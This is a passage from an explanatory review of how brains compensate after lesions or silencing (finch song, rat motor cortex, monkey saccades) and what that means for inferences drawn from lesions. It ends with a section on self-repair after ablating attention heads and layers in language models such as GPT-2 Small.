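| Motor cortex destroyed | Rats from an earlier study by the same laboratory | 5–10 days later | Intact |
| Nif silenced on both sides | 5 finches | Usually within 20 minutes | Severely disrupted |
| Nif destroyed on both sides | 5 finches | 2 days later | Close to normal |
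| Nif destroyed on one side | 4 finches | About 1.3 hours later | Partly disrupted, then recovered |

The drug probably didn't disrupt the rats' skill by affecting more tissue than the lesions did, since the researchers estimate that it spread through a much smaller volume of cortex. In one rat, a low dose of muscimol disrupted paw movements, but when the researchers later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, it performed as before when tested ten days afterwards. Suddenly adding activity also impaired the skill in five other rats. The researchers used light to stimulate motor cortex neurons just as the rat first pressed the lever, and the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

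In the finches, silencing Nif made the song resemble the babbling of a young bird that has just begun to learn. Birds with HVC lesions sing similarly, which suggests that HVC had stopped working properly. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because injections above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song.

### Recovery after the loss of Nif

The early tests in the table all showed a deficit and the late ones did not, so the lesioned animals may have had an early deficit that no one observed. To find out, Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side with an electric current. The main results come from the four birds, out of 11, in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

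HVC's spontaneous activity, its firing when the bird was not singing, dropped immediately. It then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. For an exponential recovery, this means:

*remaining deficit after t hours = initial deficit × exp(−t/3.4)*

About 37% of the deficit remains after 3.4 hours and about 5% after 10 hours.

The birds began singing again after an average of 1.3 hours. Some of their first songs were unrecognisable and others stopped partway through. The syllables still differed measurably from normal the next day, but not significantly by the second day after the lesion. The pattern of HVC activity during song took until about the third day to recover. Across the 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, so the loss of Nif explains the change better than a general effect of the current does.

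The birds had regained the learned sequence of syllables by the time they sang again, but the song's speed took longer to recover. Birds with a lesion on one side sang significantly more slowly for four days, and those with lesions on both sides were still significantly slower at the end of the seven-day study.

### Why the researchers withheld practice

Animals can also recover from a lesion by relearning. They attempt the task, make errors and gradually adjust, perhaps with a different part of the brain in control. Experimenters can hardly prevent this for everyday actions such as walking or moving the eyes, because the animal practises whenever it moves. Relearning is easier to prevent for some other skills, since a rat cannot practise a timed sequence of lever presses without a lever and a bird cannot practise its song while silent.

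The lesioned rats had no access to the task for 5 to 10 days. In their first session afterwards, each rat made the same paw movements as it had before the lesion. The birds with lesions on both sides did not sing until the second day, and their first songs already resembled the originals. Neither group had made any attempts it could learn from. Relearning would also be unlikely to produce exactly the same movements, since a rat can time two presses correctly in many ways.

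This argument has two gaps. The four birds whose HVC the researchers watched recover had lesions on only one side and started singing within hours, so they did get practice. Nobody tested the lesioned rats in the first few days, so their early deficit is inferred from muscimol's effect on other rats. The case against relearning is still strong for the finches with lesions on both sides, which kept their song without practice, but the researchers did not observe the whole recovery of any animal they prevented from practising.

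In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut through HVC on both sides of the brain in zebra finches, separating its inner and outer parts. The birds' song became slightly slower and more variable, then returned almost to normal over several days. It recovered even in birds that the researchers kept from singing, and recovery was largely independent of hearing. However, the paper cites earlier findings that birds need to hear themselves to recover from partial lesions of HVC. Relearning may therefore matter more when HVC loses many of its own neurons than when it loses an input or some internal connections.

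### How a neuron could restore its own activity

Nif directly excites all three classes of neuron that carry HVC's output to other regions, according to *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird*. Losing Nif should therefore leave many HVC neurons too far below their firing threshold. Otchy and colleagues built a computer model to see whether homeostatic regulation could correct this.

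The model represents HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons. Every neuron excites all the neurons in the next group, so activity passes along the chain and produces a simulated song. Input from Nif helps each neuron reach its threshold. Removing this input slowed the activity and often stopped it before the end of the chain.

Each neuron then adjusted its threshold after every simulated song. If the neuron had not fired, its threshold fell by 1 microvolt, making it easier to excite. If it had fired more than eight pulses or two bursts, its threshold rose by 1 microvolt. A neuron that stayed silent for 500 songs would lower its threshold by half a millivolt, from −50 to −50.5 millivolts. Adjustments this small were enough to restore complete songs at nearly their original speed.

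This explains how a bird could recover a particular song without practising it. The order of the syllables depends on which neurons excite which, and the loss of Nif leaves those connections in place. Once the neurons can fire again, the old sequence returns. In Butz and van Ooyen's model of growth, by contrast, a neuron could reach its target activity through the wrong connections.

The birds' songs slowed down and stopped early after the lesion, as the model predicted, but this is only modest support for the model because the researchers had chosen its parameters to approximate the birds' results. In the model, changing the neurons' electrical resistance or the strength of their synapses worked about as well as changing their thresholds, so the recovery does not show which of these changes took place in the birds. The model makes its adjustments once per simulated song, but some birds recovered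 without singing. In those birds, the adjustments would have to depend on HVC's activity at other times, perhaps during sleep. In the four recorded birds, the timing of HVC's activity during song recovered mainly overnight, while its overall strength recovered during the day.

Homeostatic regulation may have a similar role in crustaceans. A group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in their digestive system stops working normally when it loses certain inputs from elsewhere in the nervous system, but recovers a stable rhythm within hours to days. Both Sakurai and colleagues and Otchy and colleagues cite this recovery as a parallel to their own findings.

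### Could another input have replaced Nif?

HVC has several other sources of excitation, so it could have recovered by recruiting them. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* by destroying Nif and two of the other sources, Av and mMAN, in the same birds. They also destroyed lMAN, an area involved in song learning. The song worsened briefly, then quickly returned to its earlier state. Recovery from the loss of Nif therefore can't depend on Av or mMAN.

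These birds still had Uva, an area of the thalamus that also excites HVC. In another group, Trusel and colleagues destroyed an average of 87.5% of Uva while sparing the tissue around it. Those birds could sing the full sequence of syllables within about a week, although they often failed to start it. No bird lost all four sources of input, so Uva could still have helped in the birds without Nif. Even so, the results suggest that recovery took place largely within HVC.

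Otchy and colleagues describe an input like Nif's as permissive, meaning that HVC at first needs its excitation to work normally but does not get information about the song from it. Trusel and colleagues also found, consistent with this description, that briefly exciting the ends of Nif's axons in HVC during singing did not change the song. HVC apparently tolerates extra excitation from Nif much better than its sudden loss.

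### Muting neurons inside HVC

In *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large scale neuronal perturbation* (2024), Wang, Torok and colleagues at Caltech tested what happens when many of HVC's own neurons stop contributing. They used viruses to alter most of HVC's projection neurons, the excitatory cells that send signals to other regions. In some birds, the virus carried a gene for part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from releasing its chemical signal. In others, it carried a gene for a sodium channel that disturbed the neurons' firing.

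The birds' songs deteriorated severely but recovered fully within two weeks. Birds prevented from singing also improved substantially, so practice was not necessary for much of the recovery.

Unaltered neurons in HVC began to receive more excitatory input. When the researchers muted projection neurons on only one side of the brain, the small excitatory currents in unaltered neurons became more than twice as frequent on that side and did not change on the other. This comparison used three or four birds per group. Homeostatic regulation would produce this increase in neurons that had lost some of their excitation, but the increase could come from new synapses as well as from stronger use of old ones, since two weeks is long enough for some growth.

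It is less clear how these birds recovered their own songs. In Caltech's *Birds overcome brain damage to sing again*, team member Carlos Lois suggests that the original song is stored somewhere in the brain and that the birds use it to rewire themselves. Another possibility comes from the team's computer model, which restores a sequence without comparing the result with a stored copy. It uses rules that regulate the activity of single neurons and of the whole population. This could work in a bird only if enough of the song's order survived in the connections of HVC.

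Recovery took much longer when the group muted HVC's inhibitory neurons. Torok and colleagues report in *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* that the song began to deteriorate two to five days after the virus injection and soon sounded nothing like the original. It remained degraded for 40 to 70 days, and by about day 70 it was again very similar to the song before the injection. Practice may have contributed, because these birds sang throughout, unlike the birds in the earlier experiment that could not sing.

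Young finches need lMAN to learn their song by trial and error. To test whether the birds had relearned the song in the same way, the researchers destroyed lMAN in three birds before muting the inhibitory neurons. All three lost their song and recovered it, which suggests that the recovery used a different mechanism. But a reviewer for the journal eLife objected that the paper supports this claim only with example recordings, without measuring how the songs changed. Another reviewer wanted proof that the virus had reached only inhibitory neurons, since otherwise the slower recovery might not be due to a loss of inhibition.

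The other samples were small too. The comparison of song features over time used four treated birds and two controls, and the continuous recordings from HVC used two of each. The researchers also made separate recordings from four treated birds at about day 70 and from three controls. In the treated birds, neurons in HVC still fired less than normal, while neurons in RA, the next area on the route to the vocal muscles, fired more. Homeostatic regulation had not returned the average firing rate in either area to normal, although the song had recovered. The birds were resting in the dark during these recordings, so activity during singing may have been closer to normal.

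## What compensation does to conclusions drawn from lesions

If researchers first test an animal after it has recovered from a lesion, they may conclude that the lost part did nothing. If they test within minutes of silencing a part, they may see a severe deficit and conclude that the part performs a function that other regions perform. Both mistakes come from assuming that the rest of the nervous system works the same way after a part is lost or silenced.

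### The lesion argument

Suppose a woman who could read loses a brain region, P, and can no longer read. The argument that P contributed to her reading has three premises:

1. The injury removed P and nothing else that reading depends on.
2. She could read before the injury and cannot read now.
3. All her other brain regions work as they did before.

If these premises are true, the only thing missing is whatever P supplied, so P must have supplied something that reading needed. Researchers also argue in reverse that if she can still read, P supplied nothing. This inference depends on premise 3 too, and it assumes that no other region could already support reading alone.

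A scan and a reading test can check the first two premises, but premise 3 often goes unstated. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, stated a version of it as the transparency assumption, which holds that a patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" except for a local change. Caramazza also wrote that if the remaining components reorganised after an injury, nothing about normal cognition could be learned from a patient's performance.

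Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised what she called locality, the closely related premise that undamaged components keep working as they did before the damage. She thinks this is probably false in general because the components interact. Her objection applies even without recovery, since a component that relies on another's signals will behave differently as soon as those signals stop.

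One of Farah's examples is patients who lose their knowledge of living things but still know about objects such as tools. Under the locality assumption, this suggests that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately. Farah proposes instead that these patients have lost visual knowledge, which matters more for recognising animals than for recognising tools. Their other knowledge of animals then suffers too, because it normally depends on support from visual knowledge. Farah still draws conclusions from lesions, but she starts with different assumptions about how the mind works.

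### Which premise each kind of compensation breaks

The transparency assumption is about cognitive functions, while most evidence of compensation is about neurons. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, argue that a brain can reorganise a great deal without violating the assumption. They discuss an area towards the back of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. When a stroke damages this area, brain scans often show that the matching area on the right becomes more active during reading.

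The right hemisphere may always have had a less efficient reading route, which the patient now uses more. This would be recruitment, which adds no new function. Or the right-hand area may have taken over the lost function. The patient would then read in the normal way using a different part of the brain, so the case could still show how reading works but would mislead researchers about where it normally happens. If the takeover also made the right-hand area worse at its usual work, recognising faces, researchers might wrongly conclude that the left-hand area recognises faces. The transparency assumption would be false only if the patient had learned to read by a new kind of process.

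The same distinction applies to the changes that follow lesions in animals. Sprouting, detours and homeostatic regulation all change how the surviving neurons work or connect, so premise 3 is false of the neurons, but it can still be true of the function, as when a finch recovers its old song. In cases of redundancy, premise 3 remains true, and the only false assumption is that no other region could already perform the function.

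Fischer-Baum and Campana's main evidence for transparency is that conclusions from patients have often agreed with evidence from other methods. This is a reasonable defence of conclusions about how the mind is organised, but it gives much less support to conclusions about where a function is located, which they accept are vulnerable to reorganisation.

Premise 1 can fail even without compensation. *Methods matter* describes experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, in monkeys that had to relearn which choice earned a reward. Removing the area by suction impaired this relearning, but killing its neurons with a toxin that spares passing axons did not. Researchers then cut the passing axons by suctioning out a small part of the area, and the deficit returned. The original deficit had therefore come from cutting these axons rather than from losing the area's own neurons.

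### Missed contributions and false ones

Recovery can hide what the damaged part contributed. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (Wurtz, 2015) describes an experiment on MT, a visual area that processes motion. Researchers injected a toxin into part of MT in monkeys that had learned to follow a moving target with their eyes. The next day, the monkeys' eyes started too slowly, and their first jump towards the target did not allow for its motion. Within about a week, their tracking had recovered. If the researchers had waited two weeks to test the monkeys, they might have concluded that MT plays no part in tracking.

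Sudden silencing can produce the opposite error, because healthy regions may stop working properly when they lose an input. The finches that lost their song when researchers silenced Nif are the clearest example. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, contrast permissive regions, such as Nif, with instructive regions, which provide information that the behaviour uses. A permissive region contributes something, and the behaviour may fail at once without it, but it is an error to infer that the region supplied the information.

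A test soon after the loss and another much later narrow down the possibilities, as the table shows.

| Soon after the loss | Much later | What this establishes | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | The part is necessary both immediately and lastingly | Nothing could replace what the part supplied, or its loss did lasting harm elsewhere |
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives | The part is immediately but not lastingly necessary | Another part took over, or a healthy region recovered from losing an input |
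| Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | The part is not necessary in either sense | The part was idle, it had a redundant partner, or something compensated before the first test |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | The part is not immediately necessary, but the behaviour does not last without it | Other parts slowly degenerated, or adapted in a harmful way |

Even a permanent deficit does not show that the removed part supplied the missing function, because removing it can damage other parts. When Quintana and colleagues removed the primary visual cortex (V1) from one side of the brain in mice, the visual part of the thalamus on that side lost many of its neurons. The mice's sight recovered only partly, possibly because of this neuron loss.

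### What survival does and does not refute

If a behaviour persists long after a lesion, the removed part is not lastingly necessary for it. For example, a rat that can still press a lever correctly ten days after losing its motor cortex can perform that skill without it. The motor cortex may still have contributed to the skill before the lesion.

The refutation also applies only to the conditions tested. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) had rats cross an obstacle course repeatedly. Rats without motor cortex did as well as intact rats by many measures, but they were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. In *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017) recommend asking under what conditions a region is necessary, because it may be dispensable in some conditions and still matter in others.

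In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposes two tests for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and getting the animal to perform the behaviour should change the part's activity. Because recovery and reorganisation can hide the effect of removing a genuine component, Craver counts a part as irrelevant only if it fails both tests. A region that is active during a task therefore remains a candidate even if its loss makes no lasting difference.

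On this view, a recovered animal may be producing the same behaviour with a different mechanism. Studying the animal can show which parts the new mechanism uses, but working out the old mechanism requires evidence from before the recovery.

### Testing early and silencing temporarily

Testing sooner and more often after a lesion can help, but animals need time to recover from surgery, so the first test may come too late to show the deficit before compensation. Reversible silencing avoids that delay, and the animal can serve as its own control once the effect wears off.

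Wurtz writes that inactivation "reveals the deficit, not the compensation". This is true in that the deficit appears before the brain has had time to compensate, but the deficit may come from disrupted activity in a downstream region. Inactivation can also leave some activity in the target or spread to neighbouring tissue. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that researchers have to trade one of these problems against the other, because covering the whole target makes them more likely to affect the tissue around it.

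Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment with three stages to distinguish a permissive region from an instructive one. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence V1:

1. They silenced V1 briefly, on a third of the trials. The mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns on those trials.
2. They silenced V1 throughout each session, for six days after a day of transition. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
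3. They returned to brief silencing. The deficit came back.

If V1 had been permissive, a downstream region could have adjusted to the loss of input during the second stage, and brief silencing in the third stage should then have had little effect. The deficit returned, which suggests that the mice normally used V1 and relied on a substitute only when V1 was unavailable for the whole session.

The mice did as well in the first fifth of a silent session as at the end of the previous one. If the downstream region had adjusted during each silent session and returned to normal overnight, they should have started each one badly and improved.

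One weakness of the experiment is that the light did not silence V1 completely. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced V1's response to strong patterns by about 76%. The mice could have learned to use the faint signal that remained instead of switching to another region. Recording from the region suspected of taking over, or silencing it as well, would help to show which happened.

Silencing may not imitate a lesion well, even if it lasts for hours. Quintana and colleagues cite a study of mice that had learned to tell tones apart. The mice recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover it when researchers silenced the cortex with light for the same length of time. A lesion may therefore trigger some forms of compensation that silencing does not.

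### Withholding practice and feedback

Withholding practice can make relearning an unlikely explanation for recovery, but it cannot show what the lost part used to do, because sprouting, recruitment and homeostatic regulation don't need practice at the task. A need for practice also doesn't prove that the animal relearned the task. Mice recover only with practice after losing the cortical area that receives input from their whiskers, but the practice may have taught them a new solution or strengthened an old one.

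Feedback causes a similar problem during temporary silencing. Slonina and colleagues point out that if researchers reward correct answers on silenced trials, they may train the animal to use another strategy or pathway. They could instead reward every silenced trial, none of them, or a random share. But if the animal can see the light or feel the cooling used for silencing, it may notice that its answers no longer affect the reward and change its behaviour.

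An animal may also be able to solve a task without using the ability being tested. Animals without auditory cortex are severely impaired at telling a rising tone from a falling one when both sweep across the same range of pitches. The impairment is mild when the ranges only partly overlap, because the animal can listen for the first or last pitch and ignore the direction. Researchers who used only the easier version would underestimate what auditory cortex does.

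### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs reading but spares face recognition, the reason might be only that reading is harder. That explanation becomes unlikely if a second lesion impairs face recognition but spares reading, a pattern called a double dissociation.

Compensation can produce a misleading double dissociation. Suppose that two regions, P and R, both take part in reading and in naming objects. The brain later compensates for the loss of P in naming but not in reading, and for the loss of R in reading but not in naming. Patients tested months after their injuries would show a double dissociation, even though both regions had contributed to both tasks. Tests soon after the injuries would have shown that each lesion impaired both.

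Actual patients are rarely so clear-cut. Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut studied patients with damage towards the back of one hemisphere. Those with damage on the left had severe trouble reading and slight trouble with faces, and those with damage on the right had the reverse. Behrmann and Plaut concluded that both hemispheres normally process both words and faces. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that each hemisphere could instead have specialised in one of them before the injury. The intact hemisphere would then have taken on some of the lost work and become slightly worse at its own. Tests in the first days after a stroke could help to decide between these accounts, because only the second predicts that the slight deficit would appear as the intact hemisphere took over.

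Even without recovery, a double dissociation does not require two separate systems. Chater's *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* considers two tasks that rely on almost entirely the same mechanisms. Damage to a small part that only one task uses could impair that task and spare the other. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks differ in some of their mechanisms, but poor evidence of how much they share.

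### The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus

Research on saccades, the rapid jumps that point the eyes at a new target, shows how much the choice of method can matter. In monkeys, both the frontal eye field, in the frontal lobe, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can drive saccades. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one evokes saccades.

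Schiller, True and Conway (1979), in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, reported that destroying either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus alone caused only subtle deficits. When they destroyed both, the monkeys lost control of their saccades. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes a test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Monkeys missing both regions could no longer direct their eyes at the pieces but still picked them out and ate them, so a general loss of motivation or movement is unlikely to explain the deficit. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, a review, notes that the deficits showed little recovery with time.

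The natural conclusion is that the brain has two parallel routes for saccades and can manage with either. If each route were ready to do the whole job at any moment, suddenly silencing one should also have little effect. But the effect is large:

- Wurtz reports that destroying the colliculus with an electric current mainly delayed saccades. Injecting it with muscimol also changed their speed, size and direction, especially when the monkey had to remember where the target was. The researchers tested the muscimol within about an hour and the lesions only after days.
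- Large muscimol injections into the colliculus on both sides abolished visually triggered saccades altogether, according to *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model*. After permanent lesions on both sides, monkeys can eventually shift their gaze accurately again, though more slowly and after a longer delay.
- Dias and colleagues found that drug injections into the frontal eye field had much larger effects than surgeons had seen in the long term after removing it. *Reversible inactivation of macaque frontal eye field* likewise describes severe impairment, in this case when a monkey had to look towards a target that had disappeared.

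Another experiment tested whether the two routes are independent. Researchers silenced the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. According to *Methods matter*, stimulation evoked saccades in only about half of the cases, and their endpoints were abnormally variable. This suggests that the eye field depends partly on the colliculus in an intact monkey. The review's explanation is that either region can compensate for permanent loss of the other, but only after a delay.

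Several findings suggest that the colliculus provides information about where to look, rather than being merely permissive, like Nif. It contains an orderly map of saccade directions and sizes, and stimulating a point on the map moves the eyes to the matching place. Silencing it on one side affects saccades to the opposite side of the visual field, and small injections shift where saccades land. A general loss of excitation from the colliculus might briefly prevent the brainstem from responding to the eye field, which could account for some of the effect, but it would not obviously produce errors that follow the map.

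The lesion results also depended on easy tests. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, presented monkeys with two or more targets at slightly different times. On these tests, lesions of the frontal eye field alone caused large and long-lasting deficits, mainly in the speed and order of saccades. The colliculus can compensate for the loss of the eye field when a monkey looks at a single target, but apparently not when it must choose quickly among several.

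*Methods matter* cites two human studies of the frontal eye field that found opposite results. In one, patients with permanent damage to the area were worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements. In the other, magnetic pulses to the same area made healthy people better at it. It isn't clear whether recovery explains the difference, because the pulses may not simply switch the area off.

### Degeneracy and its order

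Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for the ability of other regions to perform the same function, or produce the same output, as a region that has been lost. It covers both redundant regions and regions that can do the job only after changing. Kaiser (2020), in *Functional compensation after lesions*, adopts a measure of degeneracy proposed by Cathy Price and Karl Friston:

*order of degeneracy = smallest number of regions whose removal abolishes the function*

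A function that disappears with one region is first-order. If at least two regions have to go, it is second-order.

If the left and right halves of each structure count as one region, looking at a single target is second-order in a monkey that has had time to recover, because it takes the loss of two regions to abolish it. Immediately after the loss, it is first-order, because silencing the colliculus alone can abolish it. The order therefore depends on when researchers test and what they count as losing the function, and the number alone may not show either.

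Finding the order can take many experiments. Kaiser used a map of 65 regions in the cat's brain, which would allow 65 single lesions, 2,080 pairs and 43,680 groups of three. Researchers need some way to guess which regions could replace each other. Kaiser suggests looking for regions with similar connections, since a substitute for a visual area must at least receive visual information. One measure of similarity is the matching index:

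*matching index = connections that both regions have ÷ connections that at least one of them has*

Kaiser applied this to kittens that lose their visual cortex. In these kittens, an area called PMLS is known to compensate. PMLS scored 0.512, slightly below another area's 0.525. A second method, which compares each region's position in the whole network, ranked PMLS clearly first. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because Kaiser tested the methods on only one case, in which the answer was already known.

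Hearing provides another example of a second-order function. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment that silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. Silencing both caused a deficit in locating sounds as large as the one researchers often attribute to the primary area, while silencing either alone did not. If an earlier lesion or drug injection had spread across the border, researchers would have attributed the combined effect to the primary area alone.

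### Lesioning the suspected substitute

If an animal recovers after losing region P, researchers can look for the substitute by removing a second region, Q. If the deficit returns, this suggests that the recovered behaviour depended on Q. But removing Q might impair an intact animal just as much, so the experiment also needs animals that lose only Q. The full design compares intact animals with animals missing only P, only Q, or both. The case for a substitute is strongest if each lesion alone leaves the behaviour largely intact in the long run and the two together abolish it.

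Charles Mohler and Robert Wurtz came close to this design in a study of monkeys' vision. Removing part of V1 made the monkeys unable to detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field, but they recovered within about a month. Damage to the superior colliculus alone caused no such blindness. When the researchers damaged both areas, the monkeys remained blind where the affected parts of the visual field overlapped, throughout the 4 to 15 weeks of follow-up. A general effect of the second operation is an unlikely explanation, because the areas outside the overlap served as a control within the same animal.

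The result establishes that the recovered sight depended on the colliculus, but the colliculus itself may not have changed, since other regions could have begun to make better use of the signals it already sent. Other regions may also have contributed to the recovery. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* studied three monkeys that had regained accurate saccades after losing V1 on one side, and identified a region of the parietal lobe as part of the route they used.

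A second lesion can also fail to bring back the deficit. Lopes and colleagues recount how Albert Leyton and Charles Sherrington removed the whole arm area of the motor cortex in apes and monkeys. The animals regained most skilled movements, and removing the neighbouring cortex and the motor cortex on the other side caused no new impairment in the recovered limb. Later, Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole removed smaller patches from monkeys, such as the area for the thumb. After the monkeys recovered, removing the surrounding cortex brought the weakness back.

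The size of the first lesion may explain the difference. Glees and Cole left some of the arm's motor cortex and its connections to the spinal cord in place, so nearby cortex could take over. Leyton and Sherrington probably destroyed the whole pathway for the limb, so recovery would have had to depend on something else. Which region takes over can therefore depend on how much the first lesion removed. If the deficit does not return, Q may be the wrong candidate, or it may be one of several regions that could each have taken over.

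Strokes occasionally provide the same kind of evidence in humans. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite patients who partly recovered language or reading after damage to one hemisphere, then lost the recovered ability after a stroke in the other. This suggests that the second hemisphere had been supporting the recovered ability. Yet disrupting parts of the right hemisphere with magnetic pulses has improved speech in some people with aphasia, so activity there may help in some cases and interfere in others. The stroke cases also lack a control showing what damage to the second hemisphere alone would do.

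A second lesion sometimes restores a behaviour that the first one abolished. If researchers remove a large part of the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain, the cat stops turning towards objects on the opposite side. In 1966, James Sprague found that removing the superior colliculus on the intact side of the brain brought the response back. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that killing neurons in that colliculus while sparing the axons that pass through it does not restore the response. The operation works by cutting axons that inhibit the other colliculus, on the side of the missing cortex, which can then direct the cat's gaze again. The rest of the cat's brain had therefore kept the ability to respond, although the effect of the first lesion had made it seem that only the cortex could provide it.

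## Self-repair in language models with fixed weights

In 2022, researchers ablated the three attention heads that seemed to supply the answers to a simple language task in GPT-2 Small. The model kept answering almost as well as before because other components made up for most of the loss within the same forward pass. Researchers have since found self-repair in many other language models, but the share of the loss that it recovers varies widely.

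### The indirect object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit margin:

*margin = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name*

Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

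GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads each. To find the heads that produced the answer, the researchers replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, held all the other heads at their normal outputs, and recorded how the margin changed. This is a slightly looser measure of the direct effect than the one McGrath and colleagues later used, because the MLPs could still respond. The researchers then worked backwards to the heads that influenced those heads. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

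1. Some heads detect that one name, "John", has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, so most of what they copy comes from there. They also copy names in general. When the researchers computed what each would output if it read only from a given name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, instead lower the logit of the name they read from.

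### Eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues suspected that the circuit contained spare copies of some heads, so they ablated all three name movers together. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the heads lost only the information about which name was the answer. The margin fell by only 5%.

They then measured every head's effect on the margin again, with the name movers still missing. Several heads that had made little difference now contributed most of the answer. The researchers chose eight of these and called them backup name movers. A backup component is one that matters little in the intact network and much more once another component is missing. Four of the eight behaved much like the original name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two read mainly from the repeated name. The number eight is somewhat arbitrary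 because it depends on a cutoff of 2% for the size of the effect.

The list also shows why a component's large effect after an ablation doesn't prove that the component has changed. Two of the eight backups are in the same layer as two of the name movers, and the third name mover is one layer later. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so ablating the name movers can't have changed the output of these two backups. If their effect on the margin grew, the MLPs or the final rescaling must have responded differently to the same output.

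The negative name movers also helped compensate for the ablation. They lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and one of them began to raise it slightly. A counterweight is a component that opposes another's signal in the intact network and opposes it less once that signal is gone, which helps the correct answer just as a stronger backup does.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and their own set of sentences. The margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups already contributed directly in the intact model, and their direct contribution roughly tripled after the ablation, from 0.57 to 1.68.

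To check that this increase mattered, the researchers ablated the name movers while holding the backups at the outputs they produce in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably made up some of the difference. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately.

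The name movers therefore contribute a lot in the intact model, but removing them does little immediate harm. An explanation of the intact model can also leave out the backups and lose almost no accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, by ablating every head outside it. It reproduced the model's normal margin about as well as the full circuit did. The difference appeared only when they ablated further groups of heads and the whole model did much better than expected from the smaller circuit.

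### The Hydra effect

Self-repair on one task in one small model could have been a special case. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which has 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They also used a different task, recalling facts. In a typical example, the prompt is about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally, and the correct continuation is "baseball".

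For each of 1,209 prompts, the researchers recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They then ablated one layer by replacing its outputs with those from 15 other prompts in turn, and recorded all the direct effects again. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, because it would remove the layer's own contribution and might also disrupt later layers.

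The before-and-after recordings show which layers compensated for the ablation. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, its direct effect dropped to about zero and that of attention layer 20 grew substantially. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The late MLP layers contributed in another way. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the leading token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.4. If the researcher ablates the attention layer, the MLP no longer subtracts the 0.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6 even though the MLP hasn't taken over the attention layer's work.

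To measure the total compensation for an ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers:

*compensation = change in later attention layers + change in later MLP layers*

In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. For ablations beyond layer 13, compensation was on average smaller than the loss, so the ablations still did some harm. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This figure measures how closely compensation followed the loss, not how much of the loss was restored. Other attention layers supplied much of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs subtracting less from the logit.

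Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a technique that trains a network to tolerate missing parts by switching off units at random. The developers of the 7-billion-parameter model trained it without dropout or any similar technique, so self-repair can arise without them. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

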